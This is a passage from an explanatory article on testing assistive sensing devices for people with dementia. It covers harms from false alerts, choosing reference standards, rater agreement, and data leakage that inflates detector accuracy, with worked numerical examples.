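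*Remindful* does record a smaller harm. The man in the apartment would be sure that he had done something, then get a reminder about it. His wife said this confused him and he complained, "I have no idea what I really do." If the task were taking a tablet, such self-doubt could lead a man in his position to take a second dose to be safe, though this example is hypothetical.

### Believing a false reading

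Psychologists have studied this kind of self-doubt experimentally, mostly by lying to people about their sleep.

Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, gave 22 people with insomnia a wrist sensor and a small bedside display. On three mornings, the display showed a sleep quality score of either 1 (poor) or 4 (good). The score supposedly came from the sensor, but the display was a disguised pager and the order of the scores was fixed beforehand. By the sensor's estimate, people had slept an average of 7.2 hours before a poor score and 7.3 before a good one. But after a poor score they reported more negative thoughts and more sleepiness, watched their bodies more closely for signs of tiredness, and took more precautions, such as napping or cancelling plans. Semler and Harvey excluded six others who hadn't believed the scores,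 so the result applies to people who trust the device.

Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in a larger group in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia*. They randomly assigned 63 people with insomnia to see a good or a bad figure for sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, on a watch when they got up. By evening, the 32 people with bad figures rated themselves less alert than the 31 with good ones, by 0.79 standard deviations, and sleepier by 0.55. The difference in alertness means, roughly, that the typical person given a bad figure felt less alert than almost four out of five people given a good one.

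The false reading changed how people felt, but the two groups did not differ significantly on a test of vigilance, where the gap was only 0.12. Nobody received a neutral reading, so part of the difference in how they felt may come from good news lifting people's mood. Some evidence conflicts with the vigilance result. The science site Massive Science describes experiments in which people falsely told they had little REM sleep, the phase with the most vivid dreams, did worse on tests of attention and processing speed.

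In a later experiment, *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) e-mailed self-described good sleepers a single score of either 92 or 22 out of 100, supposedly calculated from their sleep diaries. Among the 46 people with complete data, the two groups did not differ significantly in how active their minds were before sleep or in how they slept over the next week. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the experiment measured sleep and pre-sleep mental activity rather than daytime functioning, and participants received a score only once.

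They suggest that healthy sleepers may be less affected by bad news about their sleep. That explanation is doubtful, because the study's volunteers averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire where a score above 5 indicates a sleep problem, close to the 9.6 averaged by Semler and Harvey's insomnia patients.

People defer to devices even about feelings they are having at the time, and not only about sleep, when they are unconscious. Hollis and colleagues tested this in *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) by presenting skin-conductance data to 64 people in three ways: as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without any interpretation. The label significantly changed the emotions people reported. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about them. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected such systems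 to measure their emotions objectively.

In a small field study of smartwatches, *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), users who were certain of their feelings trusted themselves over the watch. Some still worried when the watch showed a worse state than they felt, and a few felt that a cheerful reading invalidated their bad mood. Even a useful reading can have drawbacks. The survey *Wearable Computing for Health and Fitness* (2015) describes MoodWings, a bracelet that showed drivers how stressed they were. They drove more safely with it, but it could make them feel more stressed.

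None of these experiments was designed to study people with dementia, and the effect could be weaker or stronger for them. Someone with a poor memory has less to check a false reading against, but may also soon forget the reading. Most of the assistive systems also convey a reading indirectly instead of displaying it. For example, a voice that tells a woman to pick up a spoon implies that she had lost track of what she was doing.

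### Alerts that people stop answering

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after many of them have turned out to be useless. There is good reason to expect it with the kitchen device. Its positive predictive value is 30%, so a husband who goes to the kitchen in response to ten alerts will find nothing wrong about seven times. To demonstrate fatigue, however, researchers have to follow the same people over time and show that they respond less as false alarms add up. The studies of COACH and Remindful weren't designed to do this.

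COACH's participants ignored 253 of its 299 prompts. One woman completed a correct step after 5 of 33 correct prompts in the first phase with COACH, and after none of 40 in the second. Mihailidis and colleagues consider her severe dementia, which was worsening over the same weeks, a likelier cause than fatigue. Another woman ignored nearly every prompt about soap from the device but would use the soap when a human caregiver told her to, so she seems to have objected more to the source of the prompts than to their number. Both homes in the Remindful study had about four acknowledgements a day, which would be consistent with a household having limited attention, but the homes differed in too many other ways for that to count as evidence.

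Some care partners don't mind false alerts. Farina and colleagues report that one research team noted that even a false notification could encourage care partners to re-engage with the person. They also report that most care partners who received BESI's agitation alerts said the messages were no problem. The wife's brother in *Remindful* preferred some alert to none, because it let him follow up. The granddaughter, who was often at work, took notifications as a sign that the man was up and active.

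This is a good reply to anyone who counts every false alarm as a harm. For a relative living elsewhere, a false alert may lead to just one phone call, and the call may be welcome. The argument is less convincing for people who live with the person with dementia. The wife in the apartment was a patient herself and had no time to read the reports. The argument also doesn't cover false alarms that go directly to the person with dementia, since these don't prompt anyone else to check in. If the benefit comes from the phone call, a daily reminder to call might provide it without sensors.

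### Over-helping and lost skills

A system that prompts too readily might also erode abilities the person still has. If the speaker always names the next step before a woman has time to think of it, she gets no practice at remembering it. Mihailidis and colleagues say a device should help only when needed, partly to keep the person mentally involved in the task.

Their own study provides a limited test. A lost skill wouldn't show in the phases with COACH switched on, because the raters counted a step as independent if the person did it without *human* help, even after a prompt from the device. It could show in a comparison of the two weeks before COACH was introduced with the two weeks after it was first switched off. Out of five steps, three participants completed more on average in the later period (3.6 to 4.5, 3.3 to 3.8, and 0.1 to 0.6). One stayed at 5.0, and the other two each fell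 by only 0.1.

There was no sign of lost skill, and Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that people could start using such a device early in dementia without harm. But two weeks of one prompted handwash a day is too little exposure to support that, especially since handwashing is a lifelong habit. A convincing test would need months of daily use followed by a period without the device. It would also need a comparison group who never had the device, because dementia erodes skills anyway.

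### Restrictions after an alert

Alerts can also lead other people to restrict what someone does. A daughter who gets five agitation messages in a week may stop her father's afternoon walks. If the messages were false, he has lost the walks for no reason. Being kept indoors may then make him agitated, which would make the next message correct.

This chain is hypothetical, but nursing homes have experience with something similar: position-change alarms, which go off when a resident gets up from a bed or chair. The US Department of Health & Human Services lists harms attributed to their prolonged use. Residents may be frightened or agitated by a sound they don't understand, move less, and sleep badly because they are afraid of setting off the alarm. They may also avoid company out of embarrassment. Such an alarm may count as a restraint, since it can limit a resident's freedom of movement and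 be hard for them to remove. The *Physical Restraints Critical Element Pathway* (2023), a form for inspectors from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, prompts them to find out whether a resident is afraid to move because of the alarm.

The department's list doesn't show how common these harms are, and position-change alarms detect movement, not a cognitive state. But the harms show that an alarm can restrict a resident even when it correctly detects that the resident got up. They also suggest that a test could count false alarms as correct, because an agitation detector that sounds in the room could itself agitate the resident before a nurse arrives to check.

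### Who gets the errors

Little is known about whether these systems misjudge some groups of people more often than others. The studies that Farina and colleagues reviewed had a median of ten participants with dementia, and all came from North America or Europe. Many did not report demographic details, the type of dementia, or how impaired people were at the start. A serious problem can easily go unnoticed in samples this small. If a detector fails for 30% of people in some group, and a study includes two people from that group, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that it will work for both.

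Entry requirements can also hide problems. COACH's participants had to speak fluent English, hear normal speech and have no severe motor impairment. These rules were sensible for an early trial, but they excluded people whose movements the camera might misread or who might not follow a spoken prompt.

Living arrangements probably also matter. The man in the apartment had a wife who could correct the record when she knew he had done a task. A person living alone has nobody to do this, so the same error is more likely to stay in the log and reach a doctor.

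### A hazard table for the kitchen device

A hazard table lists what could go wrong in a test and is drawn up beforehand so that the tester knows what to look for. The table below is for the kitchen device with the camera and speaker, which here also sends the woman's daughter a weekly report on how many times her mother lost track. The severity ratings are illustrative. "Minor" means annoyance or a spoiled drink, "moderate" means distress or a setback that someone can put right, and "serious" means injury, untreated illness or a lasting loss of independence. A real team should agree on its ratings with people who have dementia and their care partners.

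The last column determines how the tester can find each error. A team that relied on complaints would hear about the startling voice but probably not about the wrong weekly report, because the daughter would have no reason to doubt it. To find that error, someone has to compare the report with video or home visits.

| Her actual state | Error | Consequence | Severity | Who would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
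| On track, pausing to listen to the radio | The speaker tells her the next step | She is startled or doubts herself, and may abandon the drink | Minor; moderate if it happens daily | She would, but she may not remember to mention it |
| On track, coffee already in the cup | The speaker tells her to add coffee | She adds a second spoonful | Minor | She might, when she tastes it |
| Lost track, with a pan on the hob | No prompt | The pan boils dry and may start a fire | Serious | A neighbour or the smoke alarm, perhaps too late |
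| Lost track earlier, now pouring boiling water | The prompt comes late | She looks round for the voice and scalds her hand | Serious | Her daughter would see the burn but might not connect it with the device |
| Standing still because she is dizzy | The device infers that she has lost track and tells her to stir | The dizziness goes untreated and she may fall | Serious | Nobody, until someone visits |
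| On track but slow, because of a sore wrist | The weekly report shows more confusion | Her daughter takes the kettle away | Serious | Probably nobody, since the report looks plausible |
| Often losing track, while steam clouds the lens | The weekly report shows no confusion | Her daughter puts off arranging more help | Moderate to serious | Only someone who checks the camera |

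## Finding a true answer to compare the system with

Filling in the two-by-two table for the kitchen device requires knowing in which 50 of the 1,000 decision windows the woman had lost track. No instrument can measure this directly, so testers have to use a substitute as their reference standard. They can give the person a task meant to cause the state, ask the person about it, test the person, or have somebody else watch. Each of these methods is sometimes wrong, and its errors look like the system's errors in the final score.

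### Causing the state with a task

In an n-back task, a person watches a series of items and indicates whether each one matches the item *n* places earlier. One back is easy, and three back is hard for almost everyone. Testers can vary the difficulty of timed arithmetic in a similar way. They then label every window of data from the hard condition "overloaded" and every one from the easy condition "not overloaded".

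Those labels describe the task, and people react to the same task differently. In *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load*, Liu, Chiossi and colleagues (2026) had 29 people answer 48 multiple-choice questions while sensors recorded their hearts, skin, eyes and mouse movements. Half the questions were hard, and half came with a 15-second countdown. After each question, people rated how difficult and how stressful it had been. On average, they found the hard questions harder and the timed ones more stressful, as intended. But the bodily signs of a countdown differed from those of reported stress. During a countdown, people blinked less and paused the mouse less often. When they reported stress, neither change appeared, and their pupils were wider.

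The choice of label also changed the score. Liu and colleagues trained programs to sort the questions into four classes (relaxed or stressed, easy or difficult) and tested them on people whose data the programs had not seen. One type of program, a random forest, was 35% accurate with labels from the task and 46% accurate with labels from people's own ratings. However, its macro F1 score, which gives the four classes equal weight however common they are, fell from 0.34 to 0.32. Liu and colleagues concluded that programs trained on self-reports did substantially better, but the self-reported classes were probably unequal in size, so a program could gain accuracy just by favouring the common ones. The researchers had also removed the neutral ratings, which probably made the sorting easier.

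A task that overloads a student may be so hard for a person with dementia that they stop trying, and the tester would then label giving up as overload. Setting the difficulty for each person helps, but timed arithmetic is still not much like an everyday mistake such as picking up a fork to add sugar.

### Asking the person

In momentary self-report, or ecological momentary assessment, people report how they feel at that moment when a phone or watch prompts them several times a day. The timing matters because states change quickly. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Fatigue in Adults with Cerebral Palsy*, more than half of the variation in fatigue fell within the day, so one rating every evening would not have captured it.

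Some older adults can tell when their thinking is less sharp than usual. UC Davis Health's *Smartwatch study finds older adults can accurately judge their mental sharpness* (2026) describes 162 people who worried about their memory but scored normally on standard tests. Four times a day for a week, they rated their mental sharpness and took brief tests on a smartwatch. When they felt less sharp than their own average, they also scored worse on the tests, regardless of mood. The announcement does not report how strong the link was.

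In *Mental Alertness and Heart Rate via Smartwatch Predict Everyday Cognition*, French, Luna and colleagues (2026) found a similar link on average among 33 older adults with memory concerns. When they analysed each person separately, they found that the link was strong for some and mixed or absent for others. A self-report may therefore be a usable reference for only some people. The two studies share several researchers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

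The rating must also measure the state the system is meant to detect. Comparing an overload detector with stress ratings tests how well it detects stress. In *The impact of stress on cognitive performance in remote smartphone-based assessments* (Prieto, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 123 older adults without cognitive impairment answered very slightly faster when they felt more stressed than usual, and their memory scores did not change.

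NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is more detailed. After a task, the person rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. It suits a pilot who has just finished a simulated flight. But a woman who has just made coffee would give one set of ratings for several minutes of activity. If she lost track for ten seconds during that time, she would have to remember the lapse when she rated the task.

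Some people also don't know that they are impaired, a condition called anosognosia. It affects an estimated 20% to 80% of people with Alzheimer's dementia, according to the review *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*. The range is wide partly because researchers measure anosognosia differently and at different stages of dementia. It generally worsens as dementia progresses, so self-report tends to fail for the people who most need help. Someone who denies having a memory problem might still notice feeling muddled in the moment, but a tester would have to check that.

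Missing answers cause a subtler error. Fifield, Veerakanjana and colleagues (2025), in *Completion Rates of Smart Technology Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, pooled 55 groups of people with conditions that often impair cognition. Participants completed 74.4% of prompts overall, and those with confirmed impairment completed fewer. In one earlier study that Fifield and colleagues cite, adults with intellectual disability completed only 33%. If a woman is less likely to answer her watch when she is confused, her answers will come mostly from her clearer moments. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) warn in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* that answers may also change in quality or meaning as people repeat them.

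### Testing the person

Short tests on a phone or watch don't depend on a person's insight into their own cognition. In *Technology‐natives and technology‐adopters*, Katteri, Wilks and colleagues (2026) gave 444 cognitively normal older adults three such tests up to four times a day for a week. The tests were timed symbol matching (20 to 60 seconds), remembering where objects had been on a grid (30 to 40 seconds), and remembering the prices of groceries (about a minute).

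Katteri and colleagues then calculated how many sessions they had to average before the scores reliably distinguished one person from another. They required a reliability of 0.90, where 1 would mean that the differences between people's averages were entirely real. The symbol test needed 5 sessions, the grid test 22 and the price test 27.

A detector of momentary states has to be right about one moment, and nobody can average 27 sessions of it. If a single session has reliability *r*, and sessions are interchangeable, the average of *k* sessions has reliability

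*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Katteri and colleagues' figures imply a single-session reliability of about 0.64 for the symbols test, 0.29 for the grid test and 0.25 for the price test. So about three quarters of the variation between single scores on the price test does not come from stable differences between people. Some of that variation is the momentary change a tester wants to measure, and the rest is noise.

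To separate the two, researchers calculate within-person reliability, the share of the variation in a person's scores that reflects real change. It is usually much lower than reliability between people. Moore, Ackerman and colleagues (2022), in *Feasibility and validity of ecological momentary cognitive testing among older adults*, tested 48 people with mild cognitive impairment and 46 without it every other day for a month. A word-list test had a reliability of 0.94 between people but 0.57 within a person. For a test of remembering tile patterns, the figures were 0.97 and 0.72. *The mobile everyday cognition scale (mECog)*, a pilot in which 31 older adults rated their own thinking daily, found a wider gap, with a reliability of 0.99 between people and 0.41 within a person. These within-person figures describe changes from day to day, but an assistive system needs a reference for changes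 over seconds or minutes.

Anyone using such a test as a reference therefore needs the within-person figure. The 0.97 that a developer might quote shows that the test can tell two women apart, which doesn't help determine whether one of them was confused at a particular moment.

Improvement from practice can also look like a change in cognitive state. Prieto and colleagues' participants were about 0.43 seconds slower on a speed test in their first session than in later ones, even after allowing for steady improvement, so discarding early sessions helps. In *Capturing cognitive capacity in the everyday environment* (2025), a study of 174 people, some with mild cognitive impairment, scores on a watch version of the one-back task settled after four to six trials. Interruptions are also common. Welhaf (2025), in *Impacts of Environmental Distractions and Interruptions on Unsupervised Digital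 Cognitive Assessments*, found that older adults reported being interrupted in 12.4% of sessions, though being away from home or in company had only small effects on scores.

These tests have mostly involved people with little or no impairment. Moore, Kuehn and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of Using Smartphone‐Based Cognitive Testing Among People Living with Alzheimer’s Disease*, tried them with 31 people who had moderate to severe dementia, sending the tests to their care partners' phones. Only 23 completed any. The average completion rate was 60%, and on a test of holding back a response, people got 33% of items right. They conclude that reliable and valid data can be obtained from this group, but they report no reliability coefficient. With scores that low, it is hard to tell whether someone was having a bad moment or never understood the instructions.

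A test also interferes with what it measures. If a watch buzzes while a woman is making coffee, it may interrupt her confusion or give her a second thing to keep track of.

### Asking someone else, or watching

A care partner's diary is inexpensive and can cover months. Care partners tend to write entries after the event and round the times, and they write nothing when they are asleep, out, or too busy calming someone down. The diary therefore needs a box for "I wasn't there".

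Care partners and the people they support often disagree, and neither is always right. In *Comparing self and informant perspectives on neuropsychiatric symptoms in older adults*, Krejčí, Matušková and colleagues studied memory clinic patients without dementia. Symptom ratings by someone who knew the patient tracked memory and planning deficits better than the patient's own ratings did. But patients who rated themselves as apathetic tended to have attention deficits, which the other person's ratings may miss.

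Sometimes a person and their informant both misjudge the person's abilities in the same direction. *Executive anosognosia in progressive supranuclear palsy versus Parkinson's disease* compares ratings of planning and self-control with test results. People with Parkinson's disease reported more problems than their tests showed, by 0.94 in standardized units, and their informants by 0.79. People with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rarer brain disease, under-reported problems by 0.64, and their informants by 0.51. This undermines the common practice of measuring unawareness by the gap between the person's rating and the informant's, as in *Additive effect of patient anosognosia and theory of mind deficit*. If both under-report, the gap may be small even though the person is badly mistaken.

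A tester should therefore keep both the person's own rating and the observer's, and decide beforehand which one to use for each state. For example, the person can better judge whether they felt frustrated, while an observer can better judge whether the person picked up the wrong object.

Agitation is easier to see than confusion, but it still has no reliable gold standard, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Agitation Monitoring in Alzheimer Disease*, a summary of a 2025 commentary by Depp, Holden and Granholm. The summary reports that self-reports, caregiver ratings and clinicians' assessments are all biased. Standard scales also often cover too long a period. The Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory records how often each of 29 behaviours occurred over the past two weeks, so it can't show whether someone was agitated at five o'clock on Tuesday. For that, a trained observer has to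 record behaviour as it happens. *Social interaction of people living with dementia in residential long-term care* used observers this way in German care homes, so that residents did not have to keep recalling and writing down their day.

Video lets several people replay and label the same few seconds, but it cannot show a state that has no outward sign. A woman trying to remember a name may look the same as a woman listening to the radio.

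| Reference | Time resolution | Burden | Reliability | Breaks down for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory task | Seconds to minutes | A supervised session | The label is certain for the task but not for the state | People who can't follow the task or who give up |
| Momentary self-report | The moment of the prompt, a few times a day | Under a minute per prompt, for weeks | *The mobile everyday cognition scale (mECog)*: 0.99 between people, 0.41 within a person | People unaware of their impairment or unable to answer a prompt |
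| NASA-TLX | One whole task | Six ratings after each task | Measured mostly in healthy adults | People who can't remember or compare their experiences |
| Phone or watch tests | One to several minutes | Several tests a day | Moore, Ackerman and colleagues: 0.94 to 0.97 between people, 0.57 to 0.72 within a person | People with moderate or severe dementia; poor sight or hand control |
| Care partner diary | Minutes to hours | Daily writing by a busy person | Hard to measure with only one care partner | People who live alone; nights and absences |
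| Trained observer | Seconds to minutes | An hour of staff time or more per hour observed | Varies by team and scale | People who behave differently when watched; states without outward signs |
| Annotated video | Seconds | Cameras in the home, then hours of labelling | Varies by team and definition | People who refuse cameras; states without outward signs |

### Agreement between raters

When the reference is a human judgement, the tester should have at least two people label the same recordings separately. For example, two observers might label the 1,000 windows from the kitchen and each mark 50 as "lost track".

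| | Second observer: lost track | Second observer: on track | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First observer: lost track | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| First observer: on track | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 windows, or 96%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each marked 50 windows at random would agree on about 90.5%, because nearly all the windows are quiet. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

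kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The probability that both say "lost track" or both say "on track" by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Kappa depends on how common the state is. In recordings where each observer marked half the windows as "lost track", the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92, because chance agreement would be 50%. A tester should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa, so that readers can see, for example, that the second observer marked only 30 of the 50 windows the first observer marked.

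Two observers can have a high kappa and still both be wrong. If both count every pause as confusion, they will agree but mislabel a pause to listen to the radio.

### What an imperfect reference does to the score

Suppose a detector is perfect, the state is present in 5% of windows, and the reference has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Most testers would be glad of such a reference. In 10,000 windows, the result would be:

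| | Reference: present | Reference: absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector acts (state truly present) | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Detector does not act (state truly absent) | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The reference marks 875 windows as positive, but 475 of them are false alarms. The detector correctly leaves those 475 unflagged, but the tester scores each one as a miss, so the detector's apparent sensitivity is 400 / 875, or about 46%. The tester also counts the 100 windows that the reference missed as false alarms by the detector, so the detector's apparent positive predictive value is 400 / 500, or 80%.

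The formula is the one for positive predictive value, applied to the reference, with *p* again as the share of windows in which the state is present:

apparent sensitivity of a perfect detector = (reference sensitivity × *p*) / (reference sensitivity × *p* + (1 − reference specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When the state is rare, the reference's specificity matters far more than its sensitivity. The detector's apparent sensitivity would rise to 81% if the reference's specificity increased from 95% to 99%, but only to 51% if the reference's sensitivity increased from 80% to 100%. Observers of a rare state should therefore spend any extra time double-checking the windows they marked as positive.

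For a detector that makes errors of its own, the numerator has two parts, because the detector and the reference can agree on a positive by both being right or both being wrong:

apparent sensitivity = (*p* × *R* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *d*) / (*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *r*).

Here *R* and *D* are the sensitivities of the reference and the detector, and *r* and *d* are their false-alarm rates in windows where the state is absent. The kitchen device has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, but its apparent sensitivity is 42%. A perfect detector's is 46%, so the two look nearly the same. Apparent specificity separates them better, at 89% for the device and 99% for the perfect detector.

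Both formulas assume that the person either is or isn't in the state during each window, and that the reference's error rates are known. The second also assumes that the detector and the reference make errors independently given the true state, which is often false. If the camera software and the person labelling the video both mistake radio-listening for confusion, the detector will look better than it is. In the extreme case, a detector that copied every mistake in the reference would appear to have 100% sensitivity. This can happen when a detector is trained on one annotator's labels and scored against the same annotator's labels, so different people should label the test recordings.

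### Reducing the damage

A tester can combine two references by counting a window as positive only if both mark it. If each has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity and their errors are independent, the pair has 64% sensitivity and 99.75% specificity. Using the pair instead of one reference raises a perfect detector's apparent sensitivity from 46% to 93%, but lowers its apparent positive predictive value from 80% to 64%, because the pair misses more true cases. A third judge can settle disagreements between the references. The judge should not review only the windows where the system disagrees with the reference, since that could overturn labels that lower the system's score but never labels that raise it.

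Latent class models treat the true state as unknown and estimate it from how several imperfect measures agree. Three yes-or-no measures have eight possible patterns of answers, which give seven independent frequencies. The model has seven unknowns: how common the state is, and the sensitivity and specificity of each measure. The frequencies are just enough to solve for these, with none left over to check the assumptions. Two measures give three frequencies for five unknowns, which is too few without outside information. The basic model also assumes independent errors, so it counts a mistake shared by two measures as evidence that both were right. The hidden state it finds is whatever the measures have in common, which could be standing still rather than a cognitive state.

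An annotator who knows that the device raised an alarm will look harder for confusion, so the tester needs to hide the system's output. Removing the alarm log is not enough if the annotator can hear the device's prompt in the video or see the person being recorded turn towards the loudspeaker. The tester can record with the loudspeaker switched off, or end each clip before the prompt.

To find misses, a tester has to label some of the periods in which the device did nothing. Labelling only the alarms takes less work, but it gives only the positive predictive value. In the kitchen example, the tester could label all 135 windows in which the device acted and a random fifth of the 865 in which it didn't, mixed together so that annotators can't tell which is which. If the state is present in 2 of the 173 sampled quiet windows, the estimate is 10 misses overall. With 40 correct alarms, that gives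 a sensitivity of 40 / 50, or 80%. But the sample could easily have contained none or 5, which would have put the sensitivity at 100% or 62%. For a rare state, the tester needs to label many more quiet windows.

A system's score means more when reported beside a second human's score, which serves as a ceiling. Suppose the original table for the kitchen device used the first observer's labels. The device's kappa with that observer is 0.39, and the second observer's is 0.58. The device has higher sensitivity than the second observer, 80% compared with 60%, but only because it acts in 135 windows while the second observer marks 50.

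A system trained on the combined judgement of five observers might match that judgement better than any one of them does, so agreement between observers is not an absolute ceiling on the system's score. Low agreement may mean that the definition of the state is vague. If two careful people reach a kappa of only 0.58 on "lost track", they should review their disagreements on practice recordings and rewrite the definition before anyone labels the test recordings.

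## Dividing the data so that the score is honest

Developers build a detector by fitting a program to training data, which are recordings that somebody has already labelled, such as kitchen video with "lost track" marked on it. They then score the program on test data, which should be new to it. If the training data contain information about the test data that the device would not have in real use, the score will be too high. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make a detector that is barely better than guessing look almost perfect.

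Leakage is easy to cause because sensors record much more than a person's cognitive state. Suppose a care home tries the father's wristband on ten residents, five of whom are agitated for most of the day and five hardly ever. A program could learn to recognize each resident by their usual pulse and skin temperature, and then label new data from the same ten people almost perfectly, but it would have learned nothing about agitation and would be useless for an eleventh resident.

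Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, measured this effect with networks that diagnose illness from EEG. When windows from the same person could appear in both training and test data, several networks scored close to 100%. On people who were not in the training data, the best network's median accuracy was 85.4% for distinguishing Parkinson's disease from good health, and 58.1% for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and good health, where guessing would give 33%. Accuracy fell much less when the networks classified real and imagined fist movements, because each person supplied examples of every category and recognising the person therefore helped much less.

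A program can also score well by recognising the session rather than the person's cognitive state. If the woman in the kitchen was confused mostly on a dark Tuesday, a program that recognises that day's dim light will seem to detect confusion.

### Two windows that share their data

The kitchen device uses four-second windows and starts a new one every two seconds, so each window shares half its data with the one before. Suppose a developer assigns the windows to training and test at random, and three neighbouring ones fall like this:

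| Window | Seconds of video | Set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | Training |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | Test |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | Training |

Window 2 should be new to the model, but seconds 2 to 4 are also in window 1 and seconds 4 to 6 are also in window 3. The training data therefore include every frame of the test window. If the woman was confused for all eight seconds, those frames also have the correct label in the training data.

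This would happen most of the time. If the developer puts 80% of the windows into training, the chance that both neighbours of a test window land there is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. The same risk applies to PV-Care's half-overlapping windows.

Overlapping windows do no harm if the developer divides the recordings into training and test sets before cutting them into windows. Assigning windows to the sets at random is still a problem even when they don't overlap. Razmara, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Best Practices in EEG Analysis*, explain that EEG recorded close together in time shares slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the same background brain state. They recommend dividing the data between sessions, blocks or people.

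Removing only the overlap can help very little, as a driving experiment shows. Khan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification*, used recordings of 38 people driving in a simulator, at night and in heavy rain, while doing an n-back task at three levels of difficulty. The recordings came from fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy), which shines light through the forehead to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The researchers used a neural network to infer the difficulty level, which guessing would get right about a third of the time. The table gives the network's best accuracy under each arrangement.

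| | Overlapping windows | Separate windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows assigned at random | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Tested on new people | 53.0% | 56.1% |

Without overlap, the random split still scored 97.3%, because the training data contained other windows from the same drivers. Almost all of the drop in score came from testing on new people.

Even the 56.1% is probably a little high, because it is the best score from 72 combinations of settings that Khan and colleagues tried on new people, and some settings will do well on a particular group of test people by luck. The worst combination scored 42.8%. Developers usually address this problem by using a third group, the validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They then use the test people only once.

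The third group can change which system looks best. Del Pup and colleagues tested four networks on one person at a time. When they used that person's data both to decide when to stop training and to score the result, a fairly large network called DeepConvNet had a median accuracy of 100% for Parkinson's disease and 90.6% for the dementia task. When they used different people for stopping and scoring, the smallest network performed best.

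### Matching the split to the claim

The right way to divide the data depends on what the maker claims. A *person-independent test*, which uses only people whose data was not used to build the system, suits a product that has to work for new users right away.

| Claim: the system works for... | Keep out of training | Shortcut this prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new person | Everything recorded from the test people | Recognising the person |
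| A known person on a new day | Whole days | Recognising how the wristband sat or how the light fell that day |
| A new task | Every recording of that task, such as making a sandwich | Recognising the objects and movements of familiar tasks |
| A new home | Every recording from that home, including those of other residents | Recognising the room |
| A later stage of illness | Everything recorded after a chosen date or a measured decline | Relying on abilities the person has since lost |

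None of the studies in this section tested a new home or a later stage of illness, so we don't know how much the score drops in those cases. For the last row, the training recordings also need to come before the test recordings, since training on a person's later recordings would give the system information it wouldn't have in use.

Most real claims combine several rows. A kitchen device on sale to the public has to work for new people in new homes, and perhaps for drinks that were not in its training data. Testing such a combination uses up data quickly. Suppose 20 people each perform 5 tasks, giving 100 recordings. To test the device on a new person doing a new task, the developer can train on the other 19 people doing the other 4 tasks, which is 76 recordings. One recording is the test, and the developer has to leave the remaining 23 out of that round because they involve either the test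 person or the test task.

### Which voice the wearer is listening to

A hearing aid can make speech louder, but when three people are talking at a dinner table, it cannot determine from its microphones alone which voice the wearer wants to hear. The wearer may be looking at their plate while listening to their daughter. If the hearing aid amplifies the neighbour instead, the daughter becomes harder to hear. Brain activity can help identify the right voice, because activity in the hearing areas follows the rise and fall of the attended voice more closely than that of the ignored ones.

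DARNet, DBPNet and ListenNet are recent programs that infer from EEG alone whether someone is attending to a talker on the left or the right. Their developers reported 95% to 97% accuracy from one second of data, which made attention-steered hearing aids seem achievable. In *CoupleFlow*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) reran these programs to find out where the accuracy came from.

In the best-known recordings, from the university KU Leuven, 16 people heard two Dutch stories at once and attended to one of them. Each person completed 20 trials of roughly two or six minutes, and the attended side never changed within a trial. The three programs' developers train on the first 90% of each trial and test on the last 10%. This keeps the training and test windows separate, but in a six-minute trial the program has already trained on more than five minutes with the same correct answer. If it can recognise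 the trial from the electrode contact, the listener's posture or the direction of their gaze, it can give that answer without detecting attention.

With this split, Alavi and Williamson got 96.8% to 98.1% on the KU Leuven data, in line with the published results. They then kept all trials containing the test stories out of training. To do this, they had to compare the audio itself, because the datasets' story labels were unreliable. In one dataset, 1,401 trials contained only four distinct pieces of material.

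The table gives the range of scores across the three programs for one-second windows. Guessing would score 50%. The last column is for CoupleFlow, Alavi and Williamson's own decoder, which compares the EEG with each talker's speech.

| Recordings | Side programs, trials seen in training | Side programs, new stories | Side programs, new stories and new listeners | CoupleFlow, new stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
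| KU Leuven | 96.8–98.1% | 41.9–52.3% | 51.6–55.1% | 60.5% |
| KU Leuven, 255 electrodes | 98.5–99.4% | 40.8–47.1% | 43.1–48.4% | 58.9% |
| DTU (Danish) | 66.5–74.5% | 50.8–54.5% | 47.7–49.2% | 61.4% |
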